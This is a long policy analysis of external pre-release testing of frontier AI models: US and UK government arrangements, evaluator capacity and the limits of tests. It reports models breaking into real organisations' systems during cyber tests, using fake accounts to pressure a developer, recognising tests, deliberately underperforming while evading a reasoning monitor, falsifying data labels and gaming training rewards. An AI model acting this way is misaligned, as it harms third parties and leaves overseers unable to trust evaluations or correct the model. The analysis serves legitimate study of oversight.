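Officials finished the framework by August 3 but did not publish it, so most of what outsiders know comes from people briefed on White House meetings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps private) that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It does not clearly define "state-of-the-art".

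The tests measure a model's ability to carry out cyber attacks (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, 2026). The framework is therefore narrower than CAISI's own work. A developer worried about biological weapons would still need a private evaluator or a separate agreement with CAISI.

The framework also leaves out open models, which anyone can download, including advanced Chinese ones such as Kimi K3 and Qwen. A voluntary scheme probably would not have covered them anyway. A person familiar with the discussions said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that such a scheme depends on companies that want to be in the government's "good graces". CAISI does test foreign models, but without the developer's cooperation it would have to wait until they were public to test them.

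The order says a developer gives access to "the Federal Government" but doesn't name an agency, so it is not clear who runs the reviews. Transformer reported over the summer that CAISI would have a "crucial" role in the voluntary standards. If CAISI's staff carry out the reviews, they will have to do so in addition to the work under their existing agreements.

It is also unclear what follows a bad result. The order gives officials no new power to block a release. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) points out that the order does not define when the 30 days start, what would justify an extension or what happens when the time runs out.

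The government's actions before August suggest that it might not let the time expire without intervening. It had asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 and had used export controls against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch, a phrase that implies permission. A company whose model did badly under the framework would have reason to expect similar pressure, whatever the written rules.

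OpenAI has since used the framework at least once. Sam Altman said in early September that the company had submitted its Astra model for review, and called the process "productive". His statement shows that a frontier developer was willing to take part, but not what the reviewers found or whether OpenAI changed anything in response.

### What remains secret

The order classified the cyber test and the threshold but not the framework itself, which observers had expected to see, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Instead, officials shared the details only with participating companies. The companies at the August meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), while much of the industry didn't know which models it covered.

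The secrecy of the government's AI review framework gives large developers an advantage. They can plan a launch around the review, while a smaller company may not know whether its next model would qualify. Stan reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) that by September a coalition from the left and right was asking for the framework to be published.

The results can also stay secret. Neither the government nor a company has to publish a review or even admit that one took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. About 100 organisations had early access to models in August, De Mooy wrote, but the government had published no criteria for choosing them. The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) said it was unclear whether the framework prevents companies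 from sharing models with foreign governments.

Semafor's *View* partly defends the secrecy. It argues that the framework is mainly useful for giving the government a head start on new cyber capabilities, which it would want to keep private whether it planned to use them or defend against them. It also suggests that the government does not yet have much of a method to hide. The first point is a good reason to protect the test questions and detailed results, but it doesn't explain why the government should withhold the length of a review or the rules for choosing trusted partners.

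De Mooy notes that under export controls, the government has for decades published the thresholds that decide whether a product needs review, such as the key length of an encryption system, while keeping its assessment methods classified. AI has no measure as simple as key length, but officials could still name the kinds of cyber ability that trigger a review without revealing how they test for them.

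In October Trump created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which could change how the government tests AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and it has 120 days to make recommendations, until about the beginning of February 2027. Its work includes cybersecurity, biosecurity, standards and how companies report breaches, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. A developer planning a spring release can't know whether the August framework will still apply. In early December the White House announced deadlines under a separate accord with six companies, but they concern internal controls and private auditors and don't settle how the government's own tests will work.

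### When the tester is also a customer and an opponent

Anthropic gives its models to CAISI while another part of the government treats the company as a security risk. In March 2026, after Anthropic refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons, the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using its technology. Anthropic sued. A California court found in August that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, but a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation in September. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

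These roles can conflict. Testers may receive a model with its safeguards removed, which is also the version a military customer might most want. Their findings could help government lawyers in court, or officials who want a reason to restrict the company. The June order calls for confidentiality, protection for intellectual property, and limits on how the government uses the models it receives. Because the framework is secret, outsiders can't check whether those limits would keep a tester's findings away from the Pentagon's lawyers.

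Critics with very different politics share this concern. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the government's role in choosing trusted partners could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration (Tom's Hardware, *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*).

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the left-leaning Center for American Progress argues that the government has in effect created a licensing system. It says a company that has just watched a rival's models go offline won't treat a government request as optional. It also gives a hypothetical example of abuse, in which a president holds back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which his family has invested. The Center accepts that the action against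 Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

There is little public evidence that the dispute has distorted a CAISI test. Anthropic renegotiated its agreement with CAISI while its lawsuits were under way, and according to Anthropic, CAISI's June assessment of Fable 5's safeguards was favourable. That month the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access to its models.

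There is more evidence for a different worry, that political officials decide which models to approve with little regard for what testers find. According to PYMNTS, Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, said a failure to hire experts and prepare had led to an "almost vibes-based system" for approving models. A developer could do well in CAISI's tests and still not know whether it would be allowed to launch its model.

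### Proposals for a more dependable system

De Mooy accepts security reviews before release as reasonable but wants fixed rules for them. Officials would have to finish each review by a deadline, give written reasons and let the developer appeal to another authority. They would also publish yearly figures on the number, length and outcome of reviews. If officials missed the deadline, the developer could release its model unless they named a law allowing them to restrict it.

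Release by default would protect companies from open-ended delays. But if a tester found something alarming on the 29th day, officials might have to choose between imposing export controls and letting the launch go ahead. Ball and Frazier's legal analysis suggests that the government would struggle to find a law that let it extend the test.

Ball and Frazier's own proposal would let the government act on a bad test result even if it can't stop the model's release. CAISI would test models for two or three weeks before launch and pass serious findings to CISA. If CISA's director judged that a major incident was imminent, the agency could draw on an existing emergency fund to help local governments and businesses protect their networks. The plan would work for cyber attacks, where defenders can repair software, but it would do much less about a model that could help someone make a biological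 weapon.

Mingyan Liu objects to a different feature of the order: the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it, so nobody outside the process can catch a mistake. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Liu proposes giving the assessments to federally funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure facilities and don't rely on money from AI developers. NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners. However, the centres already work under contracts with the Pentagon, so they would not be independent of it, which might worry Anthropic.

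Congress could give CAISI a firmer legal position. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which would establish it in law, went before the House science committee in June with $20 million in funding, the most that House spending limits allowed. Passing it would make CAISI harder to abolish and might help it recruit. A more ambitious draft, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million and put CAISI in charge of licensing private organisations to audit frontier developers, though it would not require companies to follow their auditors' recommendations. Most Democrats rejected the draft's provision to override state AI laws, which left it with almost no chance of passing in the current Congress.

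## Why did Britain's institute lose access to new American models?

In June 2026, a British minister told the House of Lords that UK AISI was one of only a handful of organisations with early access to both Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). When Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on September 1, the institute had not tested it. The press reported later that month that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The administration had already shown in June that it was willing to cut foreigners off from American models. It reportedly dropped the request in October.

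### The June restriction on foreign nationals

On June 12 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The letter covered any export or transfer of the Mythos and Fable models, including access for Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the rules define a foreign person as anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States, or any organisation not incorporated there. The restriction would have covered UK AISI under that definition.

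Lutnick cited two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the Commerce Department require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

Neither ground clearly supported the restriction. The regulation concerns particular countries, but the letter applied to foreigners from every country, including American allies. Commerce had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software remotely is not an export if they don't receive the underlying technology or source code. Someone who prompts Fable receives an answer but not the model's weights. The government could reply that a foreign company might collect enough answers to train an imitation. But Harvard Law Review points out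 that the same rules let companies give foreigners in the United States finished software, even though a skilled engineer could reconstruct the source code from it. Since UK AISI normally tests models on the developer's servers, these doubts would apply to its work too.

On June 23 a Fable customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the restriction. Three days later Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. On June 30 he told Anthropic it no longer needed a licence for either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The restriction had lasted 18 days.

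The June events are well documented because Bloomberg published the original letter and a US official confirmed that Commerce had sent it. The terms for ending the restriction are less clear. The Center for AI Safety cites a report that Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on future releases. If so, officials had some say over Anthropic's next launch even after the licence requirement ended.

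### Mythos 5.1 stays in the United States

According to Dünya's *Anthropic İngiltere’ye kapıyı kapattı*, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 alongside Fable 5.1, a public version of the same underlying model with stricter safeguards. Only "a set of U.S. organizations" could use Mythos 5.1. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

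The Financial Times then revealed that UK AISI had not tested Mythos 5.1, and reported that no major model had been kept from the institute before. The second claim is hard to check because neither the institute nor the developers publish a full list of its tests. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says only that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release evaluations.

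Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, confirmed the lack of access in a September letter to a parliamentary committee, but said the institute still had early access to some of the world's most capable models and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. According to Mint, he wrote that the institute's relationships let it test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps". That range could exclude minor updates, but Mythos 5.1 is hard to call minor because Anthropic presented it as its most advanced model for cybersecurity and the life sciences.

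Anthropic did not explain the decision, but one possible motive was embarrassment. During a UK AISI test, Mythos 5 had used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The institute had reported this over the summer. But IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) notes that Anthropic never linked the exclusion to those findings.

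Some British officials suspected that Anthropic was acting at Washington's request, according to an unnamed government source quoted in Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, which retells the Financial Times' story. This explanation fits the facts better than a grudge against UK AISI, because Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 from everyone outside the United States. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, didn't have it either and was just starting to test the older Mythos 5 after months of talks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

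The British government avoided criticising Anthropic in public. When the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked about the report in Parliament, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, agreed that AI posed risks to national security and said it could also help keep people safer (AJ Bell, *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*). A Cabinet Office spokesperson pointed to the recent test of Astra and said the institute still worked closely with Anthropic.

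Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, called the exclusion "just the start of what is to come" and argued that Britain could not base its AI strategy on the government's testing institute for more than another two years. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, said an institute that relies on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth" and that governments should make testing compulsory. But making testing a condition of sale in Britain would not have helped in this case, because Anthropic wasn't offering Mythos 5.1 to anyone there.

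### The White House request

On September 24, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cybersecurity policy at the White House, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior official said the administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. The official called this "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out" and said one reason was that the developers were American companies.

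The security argument has some merit. A short American head start would give defenders time to repair their systems, and the model or its findings could leak from each additional organisation with early access. But Britain uses much of the same software, so the delay that protected American networks could leave British ones exposed for longer.

The evidence for the request comes from unnamed officials. Politico cited people familiar with it, and Business Standard reports that a British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day. Confirmation from both governments makes the report fairly reliable. But without the text of the request, outsiders can't tell when the White House made it, how long the companies were supposed to wait, or what would count as a completed American test.

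Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, which concluded from the handling of Mythos 5.1 that the company appeared to be complying with the White House's request. This inference is reasonable, but it assumes the request was made before September 1.

OpenAI also declined to comment. Its conduct is harder to interpret because it had let UK AISI test Astra earlier that month. If the official was right that the policy applied to every frontier model, it should have covered Astra too. OpenAI may have submitted Astra to the US government's review before the British test, but neither side has published the dates.

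Two days before Politico's story, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, described UK AISI as losing access to these models too, but neither company confirmed this. If this was true, the institute could still study the versions available to customers, but it would have lost the chance to report problems before launch, and possibly the use of versions with fewer safeguards.

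British officials played down the effect of the request. The government repeated that the institute worked closely with the United States and both companies, and said of AI's risks that "no country can tackle them alone". Burnham had spent that week at the United Nations presenting Britain as an honest broker on AI and the institute as a leader in safety testing.

### Did the companies have to comply?

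There is no public evidence that the request had legal force. The June licence requirement had ended, and the government's scheme for reviewing models before release was voluntary. An administration official had said that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies", according to Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control Over Who Gets OpenAI and Anthropic’s Most Powerful*.

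In practice, though, the companies had less freedom than this suggests. CNBC reported that the government had begun approving which organisations received early access through Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's similar Daybreak programme. The White House called the approval process voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*.

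OpenAI had also limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request, although Sam Altman told employees this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

A company that refused the September request could fear another letter like the one in June. Even if a court overturned such a letter, the company might lose weeks of sales first. Anthropic had more to lose than most, since it was preparing to sell shares to the public and was in court with the Pentagon.

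UK AISI had the staff and test environments to examine Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic had worked with it on earlier models. The US government had no role in the test but could still prevent it without passing a law or issuing an order. The institute also couldn't make up for the loss by turning to another American company, because the leading American developers all answer to the same government. A government that wants dependable evaluators of its own therefore needs an agreement with the US government as well as with the developers.

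### What testing was lost, and who could replace it

UK AISI's most distinctive work on earlier Mythos models was in cybersecurity. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's cyber range "The Last Ones", succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that in May a newer checkpoint completed that range in 6 of 10 attempts and became the first to complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10. Running Mythos 5.1 on the same ranges would have shown how much it had improved on its predecessors.

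Britain also used these tests to warn the public. In the UK government's *AI cyber threats open letter to business leaders*, ministers cited the institute's finding that Mythos Preview was substantially more capable at cyber attacks than any model it had assessed before. The institute estimated that frontier models' capabilities were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months previously. Ministers had no British test of Mythos 5.1 on which to base a similar warning.

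Several American organisations could do parts of this work:

| Type of test | Possible American replacement | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber attacks on simulated networks | CAISI, or the government's classified cyber tests | Published results, and scores comparable with those from UK AISI's ranges |
| Chemical and biological misuse | CAISI; SecureBio for biology | An independent British assessment |
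| Attacks on safeguards | CAISI and private red teams | UK AISI's experience of breaking several companies' safeguards |
| Deception, sabotage and loss of control | METR | A government assessment, since CAISI concentrates on other risks |

The Financial Times reported that comparable American organisations got access to Mythos 5.1, so the model still had outside testing. But Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called UK AISI's exclusion a "worrying precedent", partly because the institute has more overall capacity than CAISI.

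Britain also can't fully replace its own tests with American ones. CAISI could no longer publish its assessments, so British officials would have needed American colleagues to share the results privately. The two institutes may have exchanged some information, but Britain would still have had to rely on another government's account of a model that might be used to attack British networks.

### The October reversal

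The Telegraph reported on October 11 that the Trump administration had reversed its decision and that American developers could again give UK AISI early access. Representatives for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to questions from Reuters, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the government had worked with Washington to keep the institute's pre-release access to the most powerful models. He credited a recent summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together. The Telegraph attributed the change to Narayan's lobbying. There is therefore stronger public evidence for the reversal than for the original request, but most of it comes from the British side.

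Narayan was cautious about how long the arrangement would last. When a country relies on someone else's technology, he told Bloomberg, "you have to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". But NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that he was "very confident" the institute would be able to test the latest generation of models. He did not say whether the Americans still expected to test each model first. If they do, and their review finishes only a few days before launch, UK AISI could have access but too little time to test the model.

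It is unclear whether pre-release testing has resumed. By late October, UK AISI had compared Mythos 5 with newer models and found that the newer ones behaved less aggressively. The institute and Anthropic disagreed about whether the cause was better training or the models recognising the test. XenoSpectrum's account shows that the institute could still study newer models, but does not show whether it received them before the public did.

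The British government is unlikely to settle the question. In January, when a member of Parliament asked which companies had given the institute early access, Narayan replied that the government does not give "a running commentary" on models being tested, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Outsiders therefore depend mainly on developers to disclose British tests in their system cards. If a card doesn't mention UK AISI, the institute may never have had the model, or the company may have left out the institute's testing.

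Anthropic and OpenAI have continued to share other information with the institute. On November 30 the institute published a letter to Burnham that used both companies' data on how much of their research AI now does. According to Inc. Russia, the institute warned that companies increasingly use their most powerful models internally for months before release and may never release some of them. Restoring the old arrangement would not guarantee access to those models, because under it the institute saw a model only when a company was preparing to launch it.

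## What else stops an external test from happening or from being useful?

Outside tests also fail for reasons unrelated to governments. An evaluator may test a model before launch and still be unable to say whether it is safe, as happened with Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026.

### Why Apollo gave no verdict on Opus 4.6

Anthropic gave Apollo Research an early checkpoint of Opus 4.6 on January 24 and another on January 26, then released the model on February 5. Apollo had 12 days at most, eight of them working days. It found no egregious misalignment in preliminary tests, but the model often wrote in its reasoning that it thought it was being tested. Apollo decided it could learn little more without substantial new experiments, which would have taken too long to develop. It co-wrote a statement for Anthropic's system card telling readers not to treat its testing as evidence for or against the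 model's alignment.

Suppose an evaluator gives a model a chance to delete incriminating records in a simulated company. The model notes that the scenario looks like a test and leaves the records alone. The evaluator can't tell whether the model is honest or behaved well only because it recognised a test. Repeating the scenario won't help if the model recognises it every time. The evaluator needs a more realistic scenario or a way to suppress the model's recognition that it is being tested, and both take time to build.

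UK AISI tested an early snapshot of Opus 4.6 for three working days and did publish results. It found no sabotage of safety research, and the model mentioned being in a test in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. This seems to conflict with what Apollo saw, though the two used different scenarios. But Opus 4.6 was better than Opus 4.5 at recognising tests when asked. Shown one simulated and one real conversation, it identified the test 80% of the time, up from 72%. Shown a single test conversation, it recognised it as a test 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5%.

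UK AISI warned that this could have affected its results. In later experiments, it tested whether models would continue a sabotage attempt already under way, and found that Opus 4.6 actively did so 3% of the time. The first test's clean result therefore depended partly on which situations it covered.

METR reached a verdict on Opus 4.6 by reviewing Anthropic's risk report rather than through a test, and it published the review five weeks after the launch. METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible, and recommended a deeper investigation of test awareness. Test awareness is less of an obstacle to a review than to a test, because a reviewer can use evidence about a company's safeguards and its internal use of the model as well as test scores.

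Apollo resumed giving assessments after Opus 4.6. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists results for GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Meta's Muse Spark and GPT-5.6 Sol. Muse Spark had the highest rate of test awareness Apollo had observed, so awareness alone doesn't explain Apollo's decision not to give an assessment of Opus 4.6. The lack of time to design new experiments probably mattered as much. As of August 2026, the list included no later Anthropic model, although Anthropic had said it was still interested in working with Apollo. It isn't clear whether Anthropic or Apollo decided against working together.

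### Test awareness can make a model look better or worse

Models can behave worse in a safety test than in real use, the opposite of the usual worry that they behave better when they know someone is watching. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study in which two OpenAI researchers, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, compared how well six models respected warnings in a safety test and in similar situations from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

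The models mentioned being in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, but what they thought the test measured seemed to matter more. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that they were supposed to respect warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in their material, presumably because ignoring the warning then looked like the right answer.

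The researchers caution that they matched tests to real cases only approximately and studied only six models. But if the result holds, an evaluator can't correct for test awareness by assuming a model is somewhat worse than its score.

OpenAI expects models to recognize tests more often, because each generation has been better at detecting inconsistent tool responses and artificial obstacles. A new model may recognize a test that earlier models did not, so evaluators have to keep replacing tests they spent months building.

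Developers have an advantage here because they can build tests from real work. OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra, using another AI system to simulate the tools. Astra's reasoning showed test awareness in 9.6% of these runs, far less often than in Apollo's purpose-built scenarios. The two results aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest outside evaluators would get more from a few days of testing if developers gave them realistic material.

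Models could also deliberately underperform in tests of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 risk report raises the possibility that a model would do this to improve its chances of release or reduce the monitoring it faces.

OpenAI tested whether it could catch a model deliberately underperforming. When it told Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When it also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor reading the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions Astra had deliberately got wrong. The same monitor caught nearly all of them with GPT-5.6 Sol. Because OpenAI had told Astra to underperform, this isn't evidence that Astra does so on its own. But OpenAI concluded that it probably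 couldn't reliably catch a model that did, and an outside evaluator with a few days and less access would have even less chance.

Some tests would be hard to interpret even if models never noticed they were being tested. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports that in 2025 UK AISI criticised much of the research on scheming for relying on anecdotes and lacking hypotheses and control conditions. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research objected that the criticism didn't apply to all of the work, which UK AISI had also acknowledged. Sören Mindermann, another researcher in the field, argued that capabilities change so fast that quick, less rigorous exploration is also necessary.

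A control helped Apollo interpret its test of Astra. After seeing the model occasionally falsify data labels in the task about AI welfare, Apollo ran the task another 20,000 times with prompts explaining how inaccurate data would harm the models being studied. At the original rate, about 34 of those runs would have contained false labels, but none did. Random slips would probably have continued, so the falsification seems to have depended on what Astra understood about the consequences. An evaluator in a hurry might well skip this control, which took twice as many runs as the original experiment.

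### Models that outsiders see late or not at all

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on March 25, 2025, and labelled it experimental. The label may have been accurate, but it did not stop people from misusing the model. Google says it gave UK AISI the model only after the public release. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused Google of breaking the safety commitments it had made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, while Google maintained that it was honouring them.

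Developers also decide when a launch is different enough from the last one to need its own safety report. In September 2026 OpenAI covered GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in an appendix to Astra's system card. A week later it added another appendix for "dots", always-on agents powered by Astra, and said they built on existing capabilities. An appendix avoids repetition when little has changed, but an agent that runs all the time has many more opportunities to misbehave than a model in a short test, so Apollo's three days with Astra provide little evidence about dots.

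Other models never reach the public, so a rule that required outside testing only before release would not cover them. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that an AI model can do damage before it has any customers, whereas products such as cars and toys suit pre-release testing because they mainly endanger their buyers. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a research model that Anthropic did not intend for general release broke into a real company's systems during a cyber test in 2026.

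Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) cites the Hugging Face break-in as another problem that arose too early in development for a test of the final checkpoint to catch. Apollo Research wants outsiders to assess training runs by examining intermediate checkpoints, training tasks and rewards, and the developer's response to warning signs.

Anthropic's account of its own training shows what an assessor who examines training might find. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model had started writing notes to an imaginary reviewer and padding its answers with disclaimers to earn a reward for honesty. Anthropic also found that some training runs had accidentally graded models on their reasoning, which can teach a model to hide its thinking. An evaluator who reads a model's reasoning for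 signs of deception needs to be told if this has happened, because examining the finished model might not reveal it.

*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, published by Apollo Research on November 16, 2026, announced that OpenAI had agreed to let six Apollo staff work inside the company for four months. They will examine whether training encourages models to subvert human control, whether tests can elicit this behavior, whether it occurs during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, but the pilot is temporary and Apollo's access is restricted.

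### When the test itself does harm

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on July 21, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own cyber tests for anything similar. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models had reached the internet and broken into the systems of three real organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic managed to contact had noticed the break-ins.

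The security company Irregular ran the test environment. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The models also lacked the usual cyber safeguards. When the models came across real systems, they mostly treated those systems as part of the exercise.

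The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and continued. Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet but persuaded itself otherwise. The research model broke into its target, then stopped once it concluded that the target was real. In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A month later it gave the models more of the blame, citing motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

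Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on July 23. It resumed internal tests fairly quickly and had resumed outside cyber tests of pre-release models by August 31, so outside testers lost at most 39 days. Mythos 5.1 launched on September 1, so they may have had less time to test it. Anthropic did not announce a pause in outside tests of biological risks or alignment. It also paused some training, and Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that most of the paused work had restarted under new safeguards.

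Outside organisations that test pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards must now accept certain conditions. By default, they must seal the test environment off from the internet and verify the seal before every evaluation. They should first let the model look for weaknesses in the environment and try to escape, under close human supervision. They should also confirm that the task has a solution, because a model that can't complete its task often looks for a workaround.

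The prompt must state which targets and actions are allowed, and give the limits as instructions ("do not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment ("you have no internet access"). During the test, software must monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and end any run that breaks the limits. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the evaluator will determine beforehand whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that breaks them.

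UK AISI's experiments with Astra support the rule about instructions. When the prompt left it unclear whether the internet was off limits, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 simulated runs. With a more explicit ban, it did so in 2 of 500.

But these precautions change what a test can measure. Real users often give vague instructions, and a test with very clear instructions won't show how a model handles vague ones. A sealed environment may also look less real, which gives the model another reason to suspect it is being tested. Realistic conditions have risks too. UK AISI had deliberately allowed internet access in the test where Mythos 5 used fake accounts against a real developer.

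### Too few evaluators, with too many ties

Demand for outside testing has grown quickly. Apollo's list has three entries for 2024, seven for 2025 and six for the first seven months of 2026. Twelve of the 16 are for OpenAI models. Two models on the list, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, came out on the same day. Apollo gave a full assessment of GPT-5.3-Codex but declined to give one of Opus 4.6. Apollo has not said the overlap was the reason, but any evaluator would find it hard to design new experiments for one model while finishing a report on another.

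Pre-release tests, reviews of developers' risk reports and exercises that attack their monitoring systems all draw on a small group of people with the right skills, and closer access uses up more of their time. METR's list of updates for 2026 includes four reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, two exercises that attacked companies' monitoring systems and only two summaries of pre-release tests, though some of its other tests appear only in developers' system cards. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI will take 24 person-months if all six people work on it full time, and they won't be free to test other companies' models. Money does not seem to be the main constraint, at least for METR, whose donors have so far met its needs.

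The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) suggests that the right mix of assessments depends on how close a model is to a dangerous threshold, how people will use it and what expertise the developer already has. This is a sensible way to ration scarce evaluators, but the developer usually judges how close its own model is to the threshold, so a developer that underestimates its model may also decide that it needs little outside testing.

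Stricter rules on conflicts of interest would make the shortage of evaluators worse. If developers applied the AI Evaluator Forum's ban on other significant commercial business to all outside testing, few evaluators would remain apart from METR and the government institutes, because most others earn money from developers or hope to. Research ties can also create a conflict. Apollo has worked with OpenAI on training methods meant to prevent scheming. This experience makes Apollo better qualified to test OpenAI's models but less independent, because during its pilot there it may end up judging models whose training drew on that research.

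### Developers without testing agreements

Amazon, Meta and the Emirati company G42 have published safety policies but are not among the five developers with announced CAISI agreements. They may have private arrangements, as Meta did when Apollo tested Muse Spark. The Chinese companies behind the Kimi and Qwen models have no announced agreement with CAISI either, and the US government's August framework doesn't cover their open models.

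Once a developer releases a model's weights, outsiders can study it more closely than almost any commercial model. They can read its internal signals, retrain it and take as long as they like. But the developer can no longer withdraw it, and anyone with a copy can train away its refusals. Testing before release therefore matters more for these models than for closed ones, which a company can patch or take offline.

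A developer that plans to release a model's weights for download can still involve outsiders before the release. While OpenAI was preparing to release gpt-oss this way in 2025, METR reviewed the methods OpenAI was using to study the model's dangers and made recommendations. METR later published a summary of its advice and how OpenAI had followed up.

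## When is outside testing required, and what if no evaluator can be found?

The European Union comes closest to requiring outside tests before a release. Its AI Act applies to any company that offers a powerful general-purpose model there, and an official code of practice calls for the makers of the most advanced models to use independent evaluators, with two exceptions. Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028, and six American companies have promised the White House to hire outside auditors. Of these measures, only the European code includes instructions for a developer that can't find an evaluator.

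### The European duty

The AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models cover those with "systemic risk", meaning that their advanced capabilities could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* says the code's safety chapter was drafted on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 companies would be affected, but it also cites estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years.

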